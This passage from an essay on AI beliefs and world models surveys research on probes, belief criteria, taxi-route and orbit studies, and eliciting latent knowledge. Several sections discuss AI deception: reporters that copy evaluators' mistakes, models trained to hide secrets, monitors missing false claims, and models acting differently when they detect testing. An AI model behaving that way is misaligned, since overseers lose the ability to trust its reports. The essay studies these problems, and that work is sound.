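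The belief might also belong to a character the model is playing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini kept answering as Qwen and was very hard to convince otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they concluded that the original instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

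In another test, Gemini was told to play a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. It assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture, as a novelist would. Models in roles like this nearly always gave their real identities when the researchers told them they could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone, and think there may sometimes be no fact about what a current language model believes.

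A probe might not help here. If it classified "the documents are secure" as false, the activations could represent what Gemini takes to be true, or only what is true in the story.

### When the readings disagree

A network could accurately record the thickness of the ice in half of its activations but compute its output only from the other half. Li and colleagues use a case like this to show why they need a causal condition. The network contains a world model by their basic definition, but it has no belief about the ice by the interpretationist's standard, because the record doesn't affect anything the network does.

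The tic-tac-toe table produces the opposite result. Searching 550,000 rows to find the program's next move is tedious, but anyone can predict the move by assuming that the program knows the position. Dennett counts a system as a believer only if this kind of explanation works better than treating it as a mere artefact, and for most people it would. Yet the program has no world model by Li and colleagues' definition.

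They exclude the table mainly because people usually want to know whether a system will keep performing well in untested conditions. If the players added a fourth column to the board, the table would have no rows for the new positions, whereas a program that represented the squares might still play well. This is a sensible reason to look inside a system, and it is also a pragmatist's reason, because the inner map matters here for what it would enable the program to do.

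Philosophers who think that beliefs are inner representations and those who think that they are patterns in behaviour can agree that some simpler systems have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each of which combines a language model with a file of memories in English. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do. A researcher can read what the agent recorded about the party, and its behaviour is hard to explain without attributing beliefs and a goal to it. It is much harder to find anything like these written memories among a network's activations.

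### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, try to combine the two approaches. They look for a marker in the activations that separates the sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false. They propose that such a marker is more like a belief the better it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

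Accuracy requires the marker to be mostly right about things the model should know. This isn't enough, because other properties correlate with truth in any set of test sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that classified common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy, but none of their sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", contained "not". The probes were not tracking truth, because their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

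Coherence requires the marker to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and the denial of either as false. Researchers can check this without knowing where the cup is. But a marker for what most Westerners believe could also pass this check.

Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the marker work for every subject, from cities to the sizes of numbers. If it does, researchers can find out what a model believes even about questions whose answers they do not know. Early evidence was discouraging, because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern of activations separating true from false could differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

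Use requires the model to rely on the marker when it produces its output. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper in the rain. Researchers could alter its activations so that the marker labels "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the marker as a person uses a belief.

The criteria handle both cases above well. The unread record of the ice fails the criterion of use, and the tic-tac-toe table has no marker to examine. The criteria also explain why a probe's high score on a test set is not yet evidence of belief.

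However, uniformity depends on the people doing the measuring. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, and accept that a model might track truth differently in each subject area. They would not then find it useful to say that the model has a representation of truth, though better instruments might make it useful. A realist will object that better instruments cannot give a model beliefs it lacked before. The objection seems right if the criteria define belief, but weaker if they help researchers tell when they have found a belief.

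One of their reasons for looking inside has also become weaker. They thought a language model's behaviour was too limited to reveal its beliefs, because it did not plan far ahead and nobody could pay it for winning a bet. Developers have since built agents that carry out long tasks, and Smolin and Wilder found a consistent pattern in capable models' answers to bets that paid nothing. Deception is now the better reason, because a model that lied consistently would give consistent answers, and an observer who relied on them would attribute the wrong beliefs to it.

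### Does good performance require a model?

If a system needed an inner model to perform well, there would be less reason to choose between the readings. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within limits, as a thermostat does with a room.

Conant and Ashby's proof establishes less than their title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that are not needlessly complicated. It shows that these regulators respond to each state of the system with one fixed action, and Conant and Ashby counted this pairing of states with actions as a model. But the action could be the same for every state, in which case the "model" would contain no information about the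 system.

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem. An observer can always interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently as information comes in. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25°C, with its heater on below 22°C and off above it. The observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is between 19 and 22°C when the heater is on, and between 22 and 25°C when it is off. In general, the belief assigned to an internal state is the set of outside conditions that can occur alongside that state while regulation continues.

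Some of these beliefs are trivial. The theorem applies to a doorstop because it successfully keeps a door open, but a doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues accept that most cases lie between the two, and that an observer has to choose what counts as the agent and what it is trying to do. Their theorem is a warning for interpretationists because it shows that being able to attribute beliefs consistently is far too easy a test. Smolin and Wilder set a harder test by requiring their hidden number to predict answers they had not used to estimate it.

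### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gets a stronger result by requiring more of the agent, which must be competent at many different goals, including goals that take many steps. The paper defines a world model as the probability that each action in each situation will lead to each result, so the definition covers how the world works, which Li and colleagues left out.

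Imagine a robot that tries to cross a windy frozen lake. It gets across 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise the wind blows it back. After each attempt, it can return to the start and try again. Researchers who do not know its success rate and cannot see inside it offer it a choice of two goals. It can press a left-hand button and then get across at most *k* times in 50 attempts, or press a right-hand button and then get across more than *k* times in 50.

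The robot cannot control the wind, so its best option is to choose the likelier outcome. It will press the right-hand button for every *k* up to 34 and the left-hand one from 35 onwards. The researchers see it switch at 35 and divide by 50 to get 0.7. By asking similar questions about every action in every situation, they can recover the whole model.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, which means that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is a true probability and P̂ the recovered one, then

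|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The robot's goal has 101 steps, one for the button and two for each attempt. If the robot never chooses badly, the error is at most √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.065. With a failure rate of 0.5, the limit rises to 0.092, but it falls to 0.009 at the same failure rate if the goals have 10,001 steps. So an agent that often fails must still have learned a lot about its surroundings if the goals are long enough.

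The agent may know little about rare events. If the ice gives way once in a hundred crossings, the error limit for a perfect agent with 101 steps is 0.014, which is larger than the probability of 0.01. The agent's choices may therefore not show whether it has learned that the ice can break.

The theorem also doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. Suppose the robot only receives goals that it must achieve with its next action. If trying to cross is the only action that could get it to the far shore, it should try whether its chance of success is 0.7 or 0.2, so we can't tell from its choice which number is correct. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at all such goals even though nobody could recover any of the probabilities from its choices.

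They tested the method in a small artificial world with 20 situations and 5 actions. As they trained their agent on more data, it achieved longer goals, and the model they recovered from it became more accurate. This happened even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen.

The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Tossing a coin between the buttons would not hide an agent's ignorance, because the agent would fail too often when one outcome was much likelier than the other. The recovered model is less precise for agents that choose at random.

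These theorems show that an agent with broad enough abilities must have the information somewhere, but not that it has an inner map. Richens and colleagues say that their proof does not establish that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it would work equally well on an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history. Such a table has no world model by Li and colleagues' standard. The researchers also decide beforehand how to divide the world into situations and actions, so the theorem cannot show whether the agent divides it the same way.

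The proof recovers how the world actually works because it assumes the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues note that the same method can recover the agent's own view if we assume instead that its choices are good given that view. Suppose the robot wrongly puts its chance of getting across at 90 per cent. It will then switch buttons at 45, and the researchers will infer a probability of 0.9. The robot's estimate is closer to what most people mean by a belief, because it can be false.

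## Testing an AI system's world model: by prediction, by structure and by use

Researchers could ask the robot to predict whether it will cross the lake, compare its predictions with the results, and discover that it overrates its chances. They could look inside it for a state that stands for the wind and check whether that state changes as the wind does. Or they could set the robot to work and count how often it does its job.

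Each kind of test assumes a different view of belief. People who test by prediction treat a belief much as Schlick treated a statement, as something that observation could confirm or refute. People who test for structure assume that a belief is an inner state that corresponds to part of the world, so a system could give the right outputs and still lack the belief. People who test by use side with the pragmatists and count a belief as good if the system uses it successfully.

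These tests can give different results. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, contrasts systems built to infer the hidden state of a situation with systems built to generate what happens next. A system of the first kind may contain all the information a robot needs but produce poor images from it, while a video generator may produce very realistic video that a robot could not safely rely on.

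### Legal turns on an impossible map

Good predictions can be weak evidence that a system has a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players take turns dropping discs into seven columns and may choose any column that isn't full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, though it keeps no record of the board. Two different positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up in one of them, so researchers have to compare long sequences of moves to find out whether a program can tell the positions apart.

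The researchers applied this idea to taxi rides in Manhattan. They gave networks the start, destination and list of turns for each ride, but no map of the 4,580 intersections. They trained one network on the shortest routes between places and another on random routes. They then checked whether each network allowed the same onward routes after two different journeys to the same intersection, and different onward routes after journeys to different intersections. They also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones and let the networks continue from there.

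| Test | Learned from shortest routes | Learned from random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection from activations | 91% | 99% |
| Treats two journeys to one place alike (score out of 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Tells different places apart (score out of 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Whole route is valid, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid with 1 turn in 100 replaced | 69% | 99% |
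| Valid with 1 turn in 10 replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid with half the turns replaced | 0% | 97% |

The network trained on the shortest routes passed the prediction test, but its performance collapsed when its task changed slightly. Even the probe, which tests structure, showed little sign of this weakness.

Vafa and colleagues also used a program to draw the map that a network's routes implied. The map had flyovers that do not exist and streets running in directions that contradicted their labels. Random errors alone don't explain these flaws, because the program drew a much better map from real routes with the same rate of random errors. But the published drawing came from the network trained on random routes, which handled detours well, so a pragmatist could fairly ask what was wrong with that network. The program had to fit every route onto one map, so the drawing may show only that the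 network had no single map, which it didn't need for most detours.

The variety of the random routes may not be the only reason the network trained on them succeeded, since it was also about 17 times larger than the other network and saw about 30 times as many journeys. Both networks are small by current standards, so their results are more useful for understanding the tests than for judging what AI systems can do now.

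### Kepler without Newton

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicts where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in systems it was not trained on.

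If the network had reached these predictions through Newton's mechanics, it should have needed little further training to output forces. The researchers gave it 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system and trained it to fill in the rest, which it did badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was

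F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which implies that the sun's pull is the same at any distance.

The task was not too hard. A simple method, given the true masses and distances, used the two most similar examples and led to Newton's law in all five samples. In a broader test with 100 small invented tasks, the network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

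Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version on three leading language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 10 of the 450 force values for each of five solar systems, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates were poor. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

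The orbit study shows that the network did not have Newton's model, but it does not show what the network had instead. To use the method, researchers must first name the world model they want to test for, a limitation Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the earlier study encoded position. That study had cut each axis into 7,000 segments and given each segment its own code, so the network had to learn from scratch that segment 3,000 lies next to segment 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate representation of distance, it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

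Liu and colleagues supplied the positions as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise during training, so that the network learned to recover from small errors, and varied how many earlier positions it received as input. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only approximately, while with just two the reverse was true.

Two positions are enough for Newton's theory because, over a short time step,

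next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A network that sees two positions has to compute something like the force, while one that sees a hundred can fit a curve to them and continue it.

The network that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions, because noise in any one position affected it less. Someone choosing between the networks by prediction would therefore have picked Kepler's model over Newton's. Liu and colleagues prefer Newton's because they think it would work better in situations unlike the training data. They offer this as speculation, but it is plausible, because adding a second star would pull the planet off its ellipse without changing the law of force.

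Both networks had internal states that matched something real, since planets move in ellipses and the sun pulls on them. The result of a test of structure therefore depends on which structure the researchers look for. Their best reason for looking for forces is the pragmatist one that people can do more with forces than with ellipses.

### The diamond and the camera

In these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, because they had a street map or had written the law of gravity into a simulation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a case where nobody knows it. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show for different ways of operating the vault's machinery, then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans may let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it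 in front of the camera, so that the video still looks fine. But an AI that predicted the video correctly must have taken the picture into account somewhere, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

To get answers, they could train an extra part of the AI, called a reporter, on cases simple enough for people to judge. One possible reporter, a *direct translator*, puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. Another, a *human simulator*, predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly, so their scores on those cases cannot show which one training has produced. When a picture hides an empty stand, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there. If people misjudge some of the training cases, the simulator scores higher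 because it reproduces their mistakes.

A positivist can easily say how the two answers differ, since anyone could walk into the vault and look. Schlick required only that such a check be possible in principle. But people can train a reporter only with checks they have actually made, and by assumption they haven't made this one. The example doesn't undermine the positivist account of meaning, but it shows that a perfect record on checked cases may be weak evidence about unchecked ones.

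Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. They prove that the two coincide for a capable enough system with enough information. Rewarding answers judged correct may still fail to produce honesty, because the evaluator judging them may be wrong. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. This second result applies to any training method that does not favour one fully capable system over another.

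That is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that honesty can't be guaranteed, but not how likely dishonesty is, and it doesn't cover a method that favours honest systems, perhaps by examining activations as well as answers. The proofs also understate the problem in one way, because they assume that the people and the system divide the world into the same variables. If they don't, as Friedl and colleagues point out, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

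### Attempts to get an honest report

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under a range of evaluators, from poor to good, and telling it which kind it faces. Once the model is in use, people would ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This could work if the model correctly extends what it learned from the training evaluators to an ideal one, but nobody can check that extension, because no ideal evaluator took part in the training.

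Researchers can create known answers to test against by training specific knowledge into a model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to keep secrets and compared methods of uncovering them. Some methods used only the model's text, such as having it write the user's side of a conversation, while others used its activations. Because the secret is known, each method can be scored clearly, but a secret trained in on purpose may be easier or harder to find than something a model learned in ordinary training.

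*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers train it on questions whose answers they know, such as what text the other model had just processed. Its answers to harder questions therefore depend on generalizing from easy cases, which is the same step that worried Christiano and colleagues.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a pair of models that need no known answers. The first describes an activation in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. During training, a description counts as good if the second model can rebuild the activation from it.

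That is a loose standard. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could separate true accounts of an activation from false ones. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the test identified the true one in all 320 comparisons. When the false account differed in a single claim, it identified the true one only 60.2 per cent of the time over 35 cases. With a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than chance. The test was also easier than real monitoring, because the second model of the pair acted as judge and could compare each account with the real activation, which a human monitor could not do. All the false claims concerned the text of the conversation, and claims about what a model is planning would be even harder to check. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions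 contain false claims about the conversation's text at a rate that doesn't fall with further training.

Behavioural tests are a weaker guide to a model's ordinary behaviour if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently.

### Should interpretability be judged by its usefulness?

Interpretability is the study of how AI models work inside. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers should judge their work by measurable progress on tasks that matter for safety. The alternative is to seek a full understanding of networks and trust that it will prove useful later, but this approach is slow and uncertain when models are improving quickly.

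Critics think researchers who adopt the pragmatic standard give up on understanding without admitting it. Studying activations is laborious, and under this standard it has to beat simpler methods that ignore the model's internals. The critics expect the research that survives to be whatever raised a score, whether or not it taught anyone how a model works. They cite the English descriptions of activations as an example. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence, and the model that writes the description may add its own inferences.

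Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say more exactly what usefulness might leave out. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its steps. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 in turn, while another computes 100 × 101 / 2. Both give 5,050, but a correct account of one program's steps would be false of the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that people who don't know a network's steps can trust it only because it has been right before, as they would trust an oracle. They acknowledge that the search for explanations that match the steps rests on the conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn.

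The critics seem right about narrow measures. A tool that catches lies in this year's test cases may fail on next year's model, and without knowing why it worked, people can't tell when to stop relying on it. But people can also be wrong about whether they understand a network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves require that an explanation be falsifiable. A good test of an explanation is whether it predicts what the network will do in conditions nobody has tried. Making such predictions is itself a use of the explanation, though not one that a single benchmark measures. Peirce tied meaning to conduct in every situation, so a pragmatist who follows him has no reason to settle for one benchmark either.

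### Is a world model enough for understanding?

Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system could track the state of the world and predict what follows, yet still not understand the world as people do. In one of their examples, someone can confirm that every step of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before without seeing why the proof works.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gives an example of the same gap. A vast arrangement of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether 641 is prime. One domino will fall only if the computer finds a divisor, and it stays standing. A model that tracked every domino would predict this, but the best explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about any domino.

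A conference reviewer asked why a world model couldn't include the concept of a prime. Gupta and Pruthi replied that if defenders may add whatever abstraction a case requires, they can call anything a world model, and no evidence will count against them. This is a good reply to someone who adds the concept afterwards, but it is weaker when researchers name the concept in advance and then look for it, as Liu and colleagues did with forces.

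Another reviewer suggested that a network which predicts how apples fall has learned the law of gravity in a form people cannot read. The orbit study counts against assuming this, because its network predicted almost perfectly but produced a different law for each sample. The same reviewer pointed out that Google's Gemini Deep Think had solved five problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which takes more than checking steps. AI systems have since proved much harder theorems. Gupta and Pruthi can accept this, since they allow that AI may come to understand things without a world model. But they decline to define understanding, which they consider an unsettled concept, so it is hard to say what a system would have to do to show it.

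### A model that sorts patients

Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads the notes on newly arrived pneumonia patients and estimates each one's chance of dying. The hospital plans to send high-risk patients to intensive care and the rest to an ordinary ward. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a similar real case in 2015. A model had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were *less* likely to die than others. This was true in the records because doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

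An example with invented numbers illustrates how the tests would apply here. On an ordinary ward, 20 of every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die. Doctors have always sent these patients to intensive care, where 5 in 100 die.

To test the model by prediction, the hospital would hold back some records and compare the model's estimates with what happened. The model estimates a 5 per cent risk of death for patients with asthma, and 5 per cent of them died, so it passes. If the hospital then follows the model and moves these patients to the ward, another 15 in every 100 will die.

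To test for structure, researchers would look in the model's activations for separate representations of how ill each patient is and what care the patient will receive. They would alter each representation and check whether the model's estimate changed as it should. They would probably catch the mistake about asthma if they had thought to look for care, but they would miss mistakes about anything they had not thought of, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. If they only read the activations without altering them, they could also approve a model that represents how ill patients are but hardly uses this information in its estimates.

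To test by use, the hospital could let the model sort patients on some days, chosen at random, and compare deaths with those on other days. This could expose the mistake about asthma, though at the cost of lives. If experienced doctors overruled the model whenever it sent a patient with asthma to the ward, the results would look good, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the model could work without them. A trial can also miss rare conditions. If the model is badly wrong about a condition that affects 1 patient in 2,000, and it sorts 3,000 patients during the trial, the chance that none of them has the condition is

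(1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

The results also depend on what the hospital measures. A model can shorten the average wait by marking difficult cases as less urgent, and this would count as a success in a trial that measured only waiting times.

Suppose the hospital also trains the model to suggest diagnoses, using the ones doctors wrote down. Doctors sometimes mistake a blood clot in the lung for pneumonia. A model that predicts the illness and a model that predicts what a doctor would write will agree on every patient the doctors diagnosed correctly. Checking against more of the doctors' notes will not separate the two models on those patients, and on the others it will favour the model that copies the doctors' mistakes. A probe fitted to the same notes has the same problem. A trial might show more deaths than expected without showing why. To find out which model it has, the hospital would have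 to scan some patients whom nobody suspects of having a clot.
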